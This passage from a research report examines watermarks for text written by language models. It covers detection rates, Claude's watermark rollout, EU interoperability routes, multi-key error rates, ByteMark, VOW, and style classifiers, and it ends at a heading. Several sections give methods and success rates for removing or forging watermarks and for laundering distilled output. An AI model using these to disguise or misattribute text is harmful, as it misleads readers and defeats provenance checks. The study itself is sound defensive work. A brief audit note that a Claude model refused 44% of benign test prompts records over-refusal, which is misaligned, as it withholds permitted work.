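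These rates are far below the 98.4% that Kirchenbauer and colleagues reported at a much stricter threshold. Their method tilts the probabilities, which gives a stronger signal, and they tested an older model. Dathathri and colleagues note that models that are larger, more advanced or trained on human ratings of their answers tend to concentrate probability on fewer next tokens. Better models may therefore leave weaker watermarks. However, Nemecek and colleagues used the simple average as their detector, and Google also distributes a trained one that performs better.

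This weakness matters for web pages, many of which are short. An English page with 500 characters of text, the minimum in the count of usable pages above, has only about 125 tokens. A SynthID-Text detector would be little help in determining who wrote a single page of that length, although someone filtering a corpus can tolerate missing many such pages.

### What a second developer needs

Kirchenbauer and colleagues named removing synthetic text from training data as one reason to build watermarks. A rival that wanted to use another developer's watermark this way would need three things, which usually don't include the model itself.

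A rival would need the key, because it determines every score, and the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. It would also need the scoring rule, which includes the formula for the seed, the number of preceding tokens that go into the seed, the number of rounds and the treatment of repeated phrases. For a trained detector, the rule also includes the numbers the detector learned from examples.

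The detector needs neither the prompt nor the model. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) define detection as a function of the key and the text alone, so it works on a web page with no record of how the text was produced. The one likely exception is a watermark that the developer switches off wherever the next token is nearly certain. A simple average over all the tokens still works, though the unmarked ones dilute it. A detector that tried to skip the unmarked tokens would need a language model to guess which they were.

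A rival also needs the right tokenizer. If one program treats "overcast" as a single token and another splits it into "over" and "cast", the four-token contexts around it no longer match, so the detector calculates the wrong seeds and its scores are noise. The developer of a closed model may not have published its tokenizer. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, an outside audit of Claude, Desyatirikov (2026) had to use a token-counting tool to infer how Claude splits numbers. Tokenizers also change. According to a developer forum post, *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, the newer model's tokenizer can split the same text into up to 1.35 times as many tokens. A rival might need to test each page with several tokenizers to cover one developer's models.

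Desyatirikov's audit also suggests that an outsider can do little without the key. It tested only whether Claude has a watermark at all. Desyatirikov asked the model to copy a string of digits and then choose one of four words, such as the names of fruits. If a key influenced the choice, particular strings should make the model favor particular words. Ten versions of the test found no sign of this in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic lists as watermarked.

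A redesigned test did find a shift in Fable, and not in two other Claude models that Anthropic listed as unmarked at the time. But Fable had refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some strings than for others, so the result was inconclusive under rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. Anthropic later added watermarks to the other two models, and one of them showed a shift of the same size without any refusals. A watermark is the most likely explanation. Still, Desyatirikov could send Claude thousands of carefully designed prompts, which a developer can't do when looking at an unfamiliar web page.

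With the key, scanning text for a watermark is cheap because the detector does simple arithmetic and never runs a language model. If one processor core can tokenize and score 500,000 tokens a second, which is plausible for such calculations, scanning the 20.7 trillion tokens used to train JoyAI-LLM Flash would take about 11,500 core-hours, or half a day on 1,000 cores. At 5 cents per core-hour, the scan would cost less than $600. Even ten times that would be trivial for a company that trains large models. The developer would have to repeat the scoring for each additional key, and the tokenizing for each additional tokenizer.

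Nemecek and colleagues point out that existing detectors calculate a score, but their public interfaces show only a verdict. They want developers to release the score and explain where they set the threshold. A rival cleaning a corpus would also want the score, so it could set a looser threshold than one meant for judging individual writers.

### Claude's watermark in use

Anthropic has not published the settings of Claude's watermark, which is a version of SynthID-Text. Nemecek and colleagues list several unknowns, including which variant Anthropic uses, how strong the watermark is, whether Anthropic switches it off for predictable tokens, and how it calibrates the detector. The detection rates from Gemma and Llama therefore give only a rough idea of how well Anthropic's detector works.

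Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because, it says, it has no lasting way to limit it to one region. Models launched since August 2, 2026 have carried it from the start, and older models were added later. *Claude-Wasserzeichen nun für ältere Modelle* (2026), a German news report from KIberblick, describes an email telling customers that marking would begin on November 3 for four older models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's current list has 19 models, from Opus 3 to Fable 5.2, and marking also applies to text that customers generate through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services. Text that a listed model wrote before its marking began has no watermark, so it can't be detected even with the key.

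Anthropic warns that the watermark may be unreliable on six of the older models (Opus 3, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5) if a customer changes temperature, top_p or top_k. The last two settings limit the draw to the most likely tokens. According to KIberblick, Anthropic advised customers not to change these settings if they rely on the watermark to meet their legal duties.

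A low temperature or a narrow draw weakens any watermark by leaving fewer choices. That does not fully explain the warning, because the published version of SynthID-Text works at any temperature above zero. Anthropic may apply the watermark differently on these models. Newer models are probably exempt from the warning because customers cannot change the settings. OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many developers' models, notes that Opus 4.7 no longer supports any of the three settings.

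Anthropic also says that the watermark carries no information about the user or the conversation. The published method adds no such information, but Nemecek and colleagues explain that a developer could identify customers by giving each one a different key, and that nobody outside the company could tell. Anthropic refers to a single key, but if it used many, a rival would need all of them to recognize Claude's text.

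A positive result means Claude probably produced or processed some of the text. It doesn't distinguish an article Claude wrote from one it heavily edited, and the ideas may be entirely a person's. Someone may also have changed the text afterward or pasted part of it into another document. A negative result doesn't rule out Claude's involvement.

A Kenyan scientist's article that Claude translated from Swahili into English would carry as strong a watermark as a product review that Claude invented. A rival that deleted every page with Claude's watermark from its training data would lose the article along with the review.

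## Can one detector read every developer's watermark?

IPTC, which sets technical standards for news media, points out that anyone checking for watermarks must currently try each provider's system in turn. A shared service could test a text for many different watermarks on their behalf, or many developers could adopt the same watermark. A shared service would require less of developers, who could keep their own methods and keys, but a common watermark would be much easier to check for across a whole corpus.

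### Four routes to a common check

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, or EU code, is a set of voluntary commitments, published in June 2026, that companies can follow to comply with the EU's marking law. Its signatories must make their watermark detectors interoperable by February 2, 2027, so that people can check a text for several developers' watermarks without running each developer's tool separately. Signatories can choose one or more of four routes:

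1. A standard interface. Every developer's detector accepts queries in the same format, and software sends each text to the relevant detectors and interprets their answers.
2. A public signpost. The content contains a mark that anyone can read and that shows which detector to use.
3. A shared detector. A consortium of signatories runs one detector for all its members' output, and any other signatory can join.
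4. Any other solution that works about as well between signatories.

Whichever route they choose, it must not weaken the other watermarks in the content, and it must include safeguards against new risks of misuse.

The code covers images, audio and video as well as text. When its drafters finished, established standards for interoperable detection existed only for signed metadata, which plain text can't carry, so language model developers had little to build on. Souverain (2025) found in *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* that researchers had hardly considered what interoperability would mean for text watermarks. According to Nemecek and colleagues, there was still no shared detection interface in September 2026.

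### Sending each text to every developer

A standard interface works for plain text because developers don't have to change their watermarks. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, describes two versions of this interface.

In the centralized version, a trusted authority runs one public website, the verifier, and developers choose whether to take part. When a user submits a text, the verifier first looks for signed metadata. If it finds none, or the signature is not authentic, it sends the text to every participating developer. Each developer runs its own detector and returns the result, so no developer has to share its key.

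Participants at a technical workshop thought that a single set of standards might be too demanding for developers. Puccetti therefore also describes a decentralized version, in which several organizations run verifiers with their own standards and a central authority decides only which organizations to trust. Each verifier might cover only some developers, so a person who found no match at one would have to try the others, which the verifiers were meant to make unnecessary.

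Either version would suit a teacher checking one essay, but a developer checking a corpus would need to send far more queries. If 20 developers took part, checking the 1.59 billion usable pages of an average crawl would take almost 32 billion queries. If each developer answered 1,000 queries a second, the job would take 18 days, and checking the 39.1 billion documents of *CuraWeb* would take about 15 months. That is slow but possible. However, the EU code encourages signatories to limit how often people can query their detectors, to defend against attacks, and limits strict enough to stop an attacker would probably stop a corpus scan too.

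The code gives some protection to a developer that doesn't want rivals to study its choice of training data. Signatories must delete submitted text as soon as they have tested it. The code also encourages them, where feasible, to accept a processed version of the text that hides its meaning. But the developer would still have to trust its competitors to follow these rules.

It would also have to trust their answers. A rival could falsely report no match and leave its text in the corpus. Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance*, mention a possible remedy called a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that lets outsiders check that a detector ran correctly without learning the key. It would make cheating harder but would not reduce the number of queries.

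Nemecek and colleagues also favor a common interface, through which each detector would return a score with stated error rates. A developer filtering a corpus would still depend on its rivals to run every test.

### A signpost made of words

A signpost would spare the developer most of these queries, because software could read it first and contact only the right detector. An image file could carry the signpost in its metadata, but plain text has to carry it in the characters or words themselves.

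Hidden characters would be simple to add, but Wang and Li (2026) note in *ByteMark* that ordinary copying can remove them, as can Unicode normalization, which converts characters to standard forms. A second watermark with a public key would be a more durable marker.

Both watermarks would depend on the same choices between words, which would make each harder to detect. In the earlier green-list example, where 60% of tokens are green, a 400-token text gives a z of 4. If the signpost controlled half of the tokens and the private watermark the other half, each would give a z of only 2.8, and the text would need 800 tokens for both to reach 4.

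Two watermarks can also share every token. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that puts two signals with independent keys into each token a model writes. One signal survives edits and the other breaks easily, so a detector can tell whether someone has changed the text. In tests on two language models, the lasting signal remained competitive with other watermarks. The method had a different purpose, but the result suggests that a developer could add a signpost to privately watermarked text without ruining the private watermark.

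A watermark that names the developer takes more text to read than one that only marks a page as synthetic, because the detector must distinguish between many possible names. But a developer cleaning a corpus may not care which rival's model wrote a page. If every developer used the same public pattern, a single test would identify the page as synthetic, and the developer could run it without asking anyone.

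Making a watermark's key public may let others copy or remove the watermark. Researchers have designed watermarks that anyone can verify but only the key's owner can produce. Puccetti considers these less robust than watermarks with secret keys, and notes that someone checking a text would still have to test for each provider's version.

### Testing for twenty keys

A consortium could instead collect its members' keys and run all the tests itself. The computing would be manageable. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026) describes such a service for computer code. Testing takes about 40 milliseconds per key, so checking an average crawl for 20 keys would take about two weeks on 1,000 processors. The earlier estimate for text watermarks suggests that simpler detectors could be far faster.

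False positives are a bigger problem, because each additional key is another chance to flag a human text by accident. Suppose the consortium flags any text with a z above 2.83, the score of the 200-token example in the previous section. For one key, this threshold wrongly flags 0.23% of human texts. If the errors for 20 keys are independent, the share of human texts that at least one key flags is

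1 − (1 − 0.0023)²⁰ ≈ 4.5%

In an average crawl where a quarter of the usable pages are synthetic, the developer would lose about 54 million human pages instead of fewer than 3 million. About 190 organizations had signed the EU code by August 2026. Not all of them run language models, but testing 190 keys this way would flag 35% of human texts.

A detector must also use the right tokenizer, and Wang and Li measured the same effect with tokenizers. They tested human texts with six tokenizers, setting each test to a 1% false positive rate. Depending on the watermarking method, between 5.4% and 5.8% of the texts were wrongly flagged by at least one test, close to the 5.85% expected if the errors were fully independent. A consortium would therefore have to count every combination of key and tokenizer it tries, including old ones. Phan and colleagues recommend keeping a dated record of each key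 and the tokenizers it works with, since a corpus may contain text from many years.

The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the overall rate at 0.23% with 20 keys, each test may wrongly flag only 0.0115% of human texts, which raises the threshold from 2.83 to about 3.68. A text with 60% green tokens would then need about 340 tokens to reach the threshold, instead of 200. The required length grows slowly as more keys are added, to only about 525 tokens with 1,000 keys.

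Many web pages are shorter than that, and a stricter threshold reduces detection most when the watermark is weak. Nemecek and colleagues found a 39% detection rate for 200-token passages. Dividing a 1% false positive rate among 20 keys would reduce that to roughly 11%, if the scores of watermarked passages vary about as much as those of human-written ones.

A consortium can divide the permitted errors unequally. If one developer's models produced half of the synthetic text on the web, the consortium could give that developer's key half of the 1% and divide the rest among the other 19. The correction would still work, and the threshold for that developer's key would rise only from 2.33 to 2.58.

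Additional keys also make it more likely that the consortium will mistake one developer's watermark for another's. *MarkTune* (2025) reports testing ten wrong keys on text from a watermarked model. Each key flagged about 1% of the texts, the false positive rate the researchers had chosen, so the ten together could have falsely matched up to about 10%. The Bonferroni correction limits these mistakes too, but identifying the source can still be unreliable when one developer's text is rare. Phan and colleagues give the example of a million documents, 0.1% of which have a particular watermark. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 0.1% false positive rate would find 900 of the watermarked documents and wrongly flag 999 others, so more than half of its matches would be wrong.

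Wrong matches matter less for a filter that covers all developers, because about a quarter of web pages are synthetic and many of the wrongly matched pages may be another model's work. A developer that wanted to accuse a small rival would need much stricter thresholds.

A consortium that collects the keys must also decide whether members send their corpora to the machines that hold the keys or receive the keys themselves. Distributing the keys would reveal each member's key to the others, while sending in the corpora would reveal members' training data. The data would at least go to a jointly run body instead of to each competitor separately.

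### One watermark for every model

A common watermark avoids the repeated tests. Developers could not create one just by using SynthID-Text with the same key, because their tokenizers would divide the same text differently. Wang and Li designed ByteMark to solve this problem. ByteMark would qualify under the EU code's fourth route if it made detection as interoperable as the other three routes do.

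Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. In UTF-8, the format that nearly all websites use, an English letter takes up one byte and a Chinese character usually takes up three. The bytes of a finished text are the same no matter which tokenizer the model used to write it, so ByteMark applies its key to bytes instead of tokens:

1. A formula combines the key with the last eight bytes of the text and gives every possible next byte a score between 0 and 1.
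2. For each token that it could write next, the model averages the scores of the token's bytes. If the letters of "tea" score 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, the token's score is 0.7.
3. The quarter of the vocabulary with the highest scores gets a bonus that multiplies the odds of those tokens by about 7.4.
4. The model draws its next token as usual from the adjusted probabilities.

A detector needs only the text, the key and the published formula. It recalculates the score of each byte, counts repeated sequences once, and computes

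z = √(12m) × (u − ½)

where m is the number of distinct sequences and u is their average score. For human text, u should be close to one half. An average of 0.57 over 420 sequences gives a z of about 5.

Wang and Li tested the method on three small open models with 1.4 billion to 3 billion parameters and different tokenizers. Each model wrote 500 passages of about 200 tokens for each of three kinds of text: web pages, Wikipedia articles and long answers to questions. At a 1% false positive rate, a single ByteMark detector found 99.5% of the watermarked passages. SynthID-Text's detector found 100% when it had the right tokenizer, but only 0.6%, no better than chance, when it had the wrong one.

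ByteMark's false positive rate was also close to the theoretical rate, which is 2.28% at a threshold of 2. Across five collections of human text, including one in Chinese and one in German, the measured rates were between 1.9% and 2.4%. When the researchers counted every repeated sequence, the rate for Chinese text rose to 5.1%, which could noticeably affect a multilingual corpus. Adding the watermark slowed one model by less than 3%.

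These detection rates would almost certainly be lower for commercial models. SynthID-Text had a perfect score in the same experiment, but Nemecek and colleagues detected it in only 39% of passages of the same length. Wang and Li used small models that had not been trained as chatbots, drew tokens from the full range of probabilities, and prevented the models from stopping early, all of which make a watermark easier to detect. Their experiments measured detection and speed but not writing quality, and the bonus changes the model's probabilities more than the standard version of SynthID-Text does. Wang and Li suggest combining ByteMark's byte scores with SynthID-Text's tournament, but have not tested this.

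ByteMark would be convenient for a developer cleaning a corpus because one test would cover every participating model, without a correction for testing multiple keys, and the developer could run it on its own machines. The result wouldn't show which company's model wrote a page, but a developer could use a second, private watermark to recognize its own output.

The common key is the main risk. Every participant needs it to write watermarked text, and anyone running the detector needs it too. Wang and Li warn that a single leak would expose every participant's watermark. If ten companies held the key and each had a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 18%. With separate keys, a leak would expose only one company's watermark. Replacing a leaked key would protect only new text, and detectors could no longer trust a match with the old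 key.

A common watermark would also not help developers recognize existing text. Google has watermarked text from Gemini since 2024 and Anthropic began in August 2026, so a corpus would contain their separate watermarks for years after any agreement. Developers would need a common detector for new text and a way to share their old keys or detectors.

### Text that passes through two models

A page may also contain more than one watermark. Someone might ask Gemini for a draft and Claude for improvements, or paste both models' answers into one article. Nemecek and colleagues consider how to check such text an open question.

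If the two models' passages sit side by side, each dilutes the other's watermark. Suppose each model writes 500 tokens of a 1,000-token article, and 60% of each model's tokens are green under its own key. A detector with the first model's key would find about 300 green tokens in the first half and, by chance, about 250 in the second, for a z of 3.2. If the first model had written the whole article, z would have been 6.3. A detector that also scored shorter sections could find the stronger signal in the first half, but each section would count as another test and require a stricter threshold.

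Wang and Li had three models write consecutive parts of the same text, up to 100 tokens each, with the same watermark key. The detector for the green-list watermark had to use one model's tokenizer for the whole text, and it found a signal only in that model's part. ByteMark's signal continued through all three parts, with no visible change where the model changed.

Rewriting is more destructive because the second model replaces the first model's words. Researchers call the presence of two watermarks in one text a watermark collision. *Watermarking Techniques for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, warns that a stronger watermark can make a weaker one harder to detect, and that someone could exploit this to erase a watermark. It suggests putting different watermarks in different parts of a document, such as the title and the main text. That could work for a single company,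 but two rivals whose models edit the same paragraph have no way to divide it between them.

Some of the damage in a collision comes from the rewriting itself, not from the second watermark. *Lost in Overlap* (2024) separates the two causes by comparing rewrites of watermarked text made with and without a second watermark. The researchers paraphrased the text, translated it into French and back, or had a model fill in missing words. In principle, the words the second model chooses are random with respect to the first key, whether or not they are watermarked. A second watermark could still do extra harm if it led the model to replace words it would otherwise have kept.

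Wang and Li found that rewriting alone can weaken a watermark. They used three models to rewrite watermarked text without adding a new watermark, then measured how often a rewritten text scored higher than a randomly chosen human one. Random guessing would give 50%. For SynthID-Text, the figure was 98% after a simple sentence-by-sentence paraphrase, 79% after a rewrite by the chatbot Mistral-7B, and 70% after a more thorough paraphrase. ByteMark did about as well, with 97%, 83% and 75%. When the rewriting models added ByteMark themselves, its figures rose to 99% or more.

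Separate watermarks offer some of the same protection to a developer that can test for all of them. If Claude thoroughly rewrites a page by Gemini, Gemini's watermark may disappear, but the page now has Claude's, so a filter that tests for both can still catch it. However, the developer can no longer tell where the text began, which matters if it wants to trace a false claim or a strange habit to the model that introduced it.

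The EU code does not solve this problem. Signatories must try to preserve metadata in files that their systems transform, but the code has no similar rule for a rival's watermark. A developer whose model rewrites a paragraph could hardly follow such a rule, because it would need the rival's key to identify which word choices to keep.

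## Does wider access to a detector make watermarks easier to remove or forge?

A rival that holds a developer's key can forge or remove the watermark as well as read it, because the key gives the score of every word choice. The rival can forge the watermark by choosing words that raise the total score, or remove it by choosing words that lower the total.

Someone who can query a detector can learn about the watermark's pattern even without the key. If two versions of a text differ by one word and get different results, the difference gives a clue about that word, and more queries reveal more of the pattern. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) write in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* that this is the standard reason for keeping detectors private, and that researchers had assumed the danger without measuring it.

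AI developers are less cautious about giving access to detectors for other media than for text. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes a public tool that checks images and audio and that outside developers can build into their own software. Anthropic's text detector is open only to organizations it approves.

### Why forgery is worse for the developer

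Removing a watermark leaves the developer roughly where it would have been without one, but forgery does new damage by making text appear to come from a developer whose model never wrote it. Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, give the example of someone who adds a company's watermark to harmful text to frame the company. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, note that an attacker could produce so much falsely marked text that nobody trusts the detector. If anyone could add a company's watermark, the company also could not rely on a missing watermark to show that a text isn't its own.

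Some misuse requires neither a key nor a detector. If Claude writes an accurate paragraph about a politician and someone changes one word to make it defamatory, nearly all of the watermark remains. Watermarks that survive editing better make this easier. Lin and colleagues define forgery as producing text that passes the watermark test but is far from anything the model wrote, so the altered paragraph would not count, even though it could make Claude appear to have written the defamatory claim.

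### How much access helps an attacker

Milis and colleagues at Meta and the University of Maryland compared attackers with different levels of access. For the removal tests, the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B wrote watermarked answers to 1,000 questions, averaging 360 tokens each. For forgery, the attackers started with 1,000 human answers. The detector had a false positive rate of 0.1%. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against a version of Aaronson's method that alternates between two keys, when the detector used both keys.

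| What the attacker can see | Removal by rephrasing | Removal by changing 10% of words | Forgery by rephrasing | Forgery by changing 10% of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.0% | 6.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Yes-or-no answers | 92.9% | 8.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| A score for every token | 99.5% | 97.8% | 6.2% | 48.3% |

Keeping a detector secret gives little protection against watermark removal, because an attacker can have another model rephrase the text. Across the four watermarks in the study, rephrasing worked between 70% and 95% of the time without any access to the detector. Access to the detector's yes-or-no answers mainly let the attacker stop once the watermark was gone, so the text needed slightly less rewriting. The answers hardly helped with forgery, which never succeeded more than 1.1% of the time.

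Token scores are much more dangerous than verdicts. Attackers who had them forged one green-list watermark by rephrasing text in 79% of attempts. A single score for the whole text is nearly as revealing, since an attacker can compare the scores of similar texts. This is a problem for developers cleaning a corpus, who would want scores instead of verdicts.

Keeping the detector secret does not rule out forgery either, because an attacker can collect a large amount of a model's output and estimate the watermark's pattern from it. Milis and colleagues could forge most texts this way when each token's score depended on the two tokens before it, but at most 3% when it depended on three. In SynthID-Text, each score depends on the previous four tokens. However, changing one token then disturbs its own score and the next four, so editing weakens the watermark faster than it would with a shorter context.

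### Publishing half of the watermark

Milis and colleagues propose a compromise in which the developer publishes one of two keys. The model picks a key at random for each token, so each key watermarks about half the text. Anyone can run a detector with the public key, while the developer tests with both.

An attacker who uses the public detector to adjust a text mainly changes the public half of the signal. In genuine text the two halves should score about the same, so a much higher public score suggests forgery and a much lower one suggests removal. The researchers added a statistical test for this imbalance and showed that the split also works with green lists and SynthID-Text.

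They then gave attackers the public score of every token. Forgers who changed 20% of the words passed the public test 99.3% of the time, but only 18.8% of their texts also passed both of the developer's private tests. That share rose to as much as 44.7% for forgers who knew about the imbalance test and held back to avoid being caught by it. Attackers who carefully rephrased text to remove the watermark succeeded up to 98.7% of the time, compared with about 81% for attackers with no access.

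The split also makes the watermark harder to detect. The detector recognized 98.3% of the untouched answers with both keys, but only 91.0% with the public key alone. When it was given only the first 100 tokens, the rates were 57.7% and 24.6%. The imbalance test also roughly doubles the false positive rate, because it adds a second test that human text can fail. It takes about 277 milliseconds of computing per text, compared with 44 for ordinary detection.

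The researchers conclude that detection could be public because the added risk is real but limited. Their results support a public yes-or-no service more strongly than they support publishing a key. A newspaper with only the public key would have accepted nearly all of the forgeries made by changing 20% of the words, and would have had to rely on the accused developer to expose them. Fairoze and colleagues had already warned about this conflict of interest, arguing that a company accused of producing a harmful text should not decide whether the text has its watermark.

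### Signatures that anyone can check

Digital signatures avoid the problem by using different keys for writing and reading. The owner signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a public one, but the public key can't produce new signatures. Fairoze and colleagues built a watermark on this principle:

1. The model writes a short opening passage as usual.
2. Software calculates a fingerprint of the passage, a short code that changes completely if the passage changes, and signs it with the secret key.
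3. The model hides the signature in the text that follows. For each small piece of the signature, it generates possible continuations until it finds one whose own fingerprint matches that piece.
4. A reader's software extracts the signature and uses the public key to check that it belongs to the opening passage.

False positives should almost never occur, because a human would have to write a valid signature by accident. But a 328-bit signature took up about 1,000 tokens in the most compact version and 2,000 in another. An excerpt is certain to include a complete compact signature only if it has about 2,000 consecutive unaltered tokens, which is more than many web pages contain.

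In *VOW*, Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared this method with several others. It detected 97.4% of untouched 1,000-token texts, but it failed when they replaced 30% of the eligible words with synonyms. The watermark made generating each token take about seven times as long and lowered a small model's score on a set of math problems from 81% to 1%. Fairoze and colleagues had found no clear loss of quality when they asked GPT-4 Turbo to grade the writing. However, its average grades were between 27 and 40 out of 100 even for unwatermarked text, so the grading may have been too crude to reveal a difference.

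Lin and colleagues propose a theoretical remedy for the fragility. Their scheme signs a fingerprint that shows whether a new passage is close to the original. The signature stays valid after small changes, but a forger can't move it to a very different passage. The detector can also reconstruct the original wording, which would reveal the change in the paragraph about the politician.

This is a mathematical construction, and the researchers have not tested it on a working model. It tolerates only replacements, so if someone inserts a word near the beginning, everything after it moves out of position and the check can fail. A longer passage also needs a longer signature, and the model has to hide all of it in the text. In *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025), Lin and colleagues found that a similar scheme for images could work in principle,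 but that the available software for judging whether two pictures look alike was too easy to trick.

### Checking a text without revealing it

VOW, the method that Luan and colleagues designed, keeps the ordinary secret key and changes how outsiders use it. It is a form of oblivious detection, in which the developer helps to test a text without seeing it, and the person testing never sees the key. VOW uses a green-list watermark in which a token's color depends on the token itself and the two before it:

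1. The developer publishes a signed record that fixes the public half of its key, the tokenizer and the statistical test.
2. The checker divides the text into overlapping sequences of three tokens and disguises each with a secret random number.
3. The developer applies its key to the disguised sequences. It returns the results with a proof that it used the key in the published record.
4. The checker verifies the proof, removes the disguise and learns which sequences are green.
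5. The checker counts the green ones and runs the test.

The disguise works because raising a number to two powers gives the same result in either order. Suppose a sequence corresponds to the number 3, the checker's random number is 2 and the developer's key is 5. The checker sends 3² = 9, and the developer returns 9⁵ = 59,049. The checker takes the square root and gets 243, which is 3⁵, the same result as applying the key directly to 3. With such small numbers, either side could work out the other's secret. The real protocol uses a mathematical system that makes this infeasible.

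With VOW, a developer could check its corpus using a rival's detector without revealing which pages it had chosen, although the rival would learn roughly how long they were. The rival could refuse to answer, but it could not falsely report that a page had no watermark.

In tests on a small model, VOW detected 99.4% of 200-token texts and wrongly flagged 6 of a million unwatermarked ones. Checking 500 tokens took 62 milliseconds of computing and required sending about 13.5 times as much data as the text itself. At that rate, if pages average 500 tokens, a large developer could check every usable page in an average crawl against one key in about 27 hours, using 1,000 computers like the researchers' and about 43 terabytes of traffic.

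VOW's watermark also lowered the model's scores, from 81% to 78% on math problems and from 55% to 50% on programming problems. When another model paraphrased the text, the detection rate fell below 10%, even with a 1% false positive rate.

Hiding the text doesn't prevent forgery, because the checker still learns the color of every sequence. Luan and colleagues used this feedback to forge 1,000 texts without the key, and all of them passed VOW's test. Each text took about 450 queries. A developer that could read the queries might notice such an attack, but VOW is designed to keep developers from reading them.

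As with a standard interface, query limits strict enough to stop forgery would also block a corpus scan. A completed scan would give the rival the color of every three-token sequence in the crawl. That table would cover most common phrases and work much like a copy of the key. VOW therefore protects the scanning developer's privacy better than it protects the watermark.

### When only a few rivals have access

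Luan and colleagues designed VOW for organizations that want to check their own documents, and Milis and colleagues mostly consider attackers who could be anyone. The risks would be different if a developer shared its detector under contract with a few identified rivals. The contract could forbid them to pass on the detector or use it for forgery, and a large company has more to lose from a lawsuit than an anonymous attacker does. Milis and colleagues suggest licensing the full detector to trusted partners, such as social media platforms, regulators and plagiarism services, and giving the public only half of it.

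Rivals already have powerful models that can rephrase text to remove a watermark, so the risk of removal is little reason to deny them a detector. The larger danger is a leak, as with ByteMark's common key, because a contract doesn't bind someone who finds the key online. The developer might not know which rival leaked it.

It could find out by giving each rival a different key and using those keys in turn, but this would make the signal under each key much weaker. In the earlier green-list example, a text with 60% green tokens needs 400 tokens to reach a z-score of 4. If ten rivals' keys were each used for a tenth of the tokens, only about 51% would be green under any one key, and the text would need 40,000 tokens to reach the same score.

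The risk that someone will use a detector to hide distillation is greater with rivals than with the public. Lin and colleagues note that if a competitor's model reproduced text carrying an unforgeable watermark, this could be strong evidence of distillation. A rival with the detector could secretly collect a model's answers, reword them until the watermark disappeared, and then train on them. To outsiders, this would look much like the filtering the developer had agreed to support.

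### Who would try to evade a corpus filter

Most people who post synthetic text probably don't care whether AI developers train on it. Some will remove watermarks to get past a teacher or a search engine, and filters for training data will then miss that text too. But the filters can still catch text that nobody has tried to disguise.

A few people might want to get false claims into training data. They could use an open-weight model with no watermark, or write the claims themselves, so keeping the detector secret would do little to stop them.

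Forged watermarks are a smaller problem for AI developers filtering training data, who can lose a few human texts without much harm, than for a person accused of using AI. A website owner might forge a watermark to keep developers from training on a page. Keeping a whole subject out of future models would be harder, because adding watermarked copies to the web does not watermark the originals.

A developer could therefore give rivals one key for filtering and keep a second for disputes over who wrote a text. If the first key leaked, filters would become less reliable, but the developer would still have evidence against many forgeries. The main drawback is that filters would miss short pages. In the tests on Qwen, the public key alone would have detected about half of the 100-token passages at a 1% false positive rate. The signal was much weaker in text from Gemma-3-4B, a Google model whose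 word choices are more predictable. At a stricter 0.1% false positive rate and normal settings, the public key detected only 1.6% of Gemma's 100-token passages, and both keys together detected 6.4%.

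## How often do classifiers fail when there is no watermark?

A developer without its rivals' watermark keys could instead use a classifier to judge each page by its style. In principle, classifiers can recognize text from old models, from open-weight models that anyone can run, and from developers that refuse to share anything. If classifiers were accurate enough, a developer could filter synthetic text out of its corpus without other developers' cooperation.

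### Three ways to judge style

The simplest classifiers measure how predictable a text is. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes one that runs a text through a language model, records the probability of each token and averages the logarithms. A high average suggests that a machine wrote the text, because language models tend to pick likely tokens. But people also write predictable text, such as recipes and legal notices, and a machine's story about an odd subject can look unpredictable. Binoculars, a free detector, corrects for this by using two language models. It divides a text's perplexity by a measure of how unlikely one model's predictions for the same passage are under the other model. An odd subject raises both numbers, so the ratio changes less than perplexity alone.

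Other classifiers, including Pangram's, are neural networks that learn from examples to tell human text from AI text. According to *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026), a classifier's makers usually collect human text from before 2022 and ask a language model to rewrite each piece, which gives them pairs of texts with the same content and known authors. Pangram also looks for texts that are hard for its classifier to label and repeatedly adds more like them to the training set.

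A third kind of classifier measures stylistic features, such as sentence length and vocabulary variety, and combines them with a formula people can inspect. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reports one that scored 97 out of 100 on a standard benchmark. After examining which features it relied on, the researchers concluded that benchmark accuracy alone is a poor guide to performance on real text.

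### The classifiers of 2023 and 2024

OpenAI released a free classifier in January 2023. In the company's own tests, it recognized 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. OpenAI withdrew the classifier six months later because of its low accuracy.

In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, published the same year, Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. On average the detectors flagged 61% of these essays as AI-generated, but they were almost always right about essays by American eighth-graders. This is probably because people with smaller vocabularies choose more common words, which makes their text more predictable. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 12%.

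In 2024 Dugan and colleagues released RAID, a benchmark with millions of AI-written texts. *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces RAID's false positive rates for free detectors. At a threshold of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, LLMDet flagged 96% of human texts, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 23%, and Binoculars flagged almost none. The threshold mattered as much as the detector. GLTR flagged 99.3% of human texts at 0.5 but only 0.05% at 0.95. A false positive rate therefore means little without the detection rate at the same threshold.

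### Current tools on ordinary text

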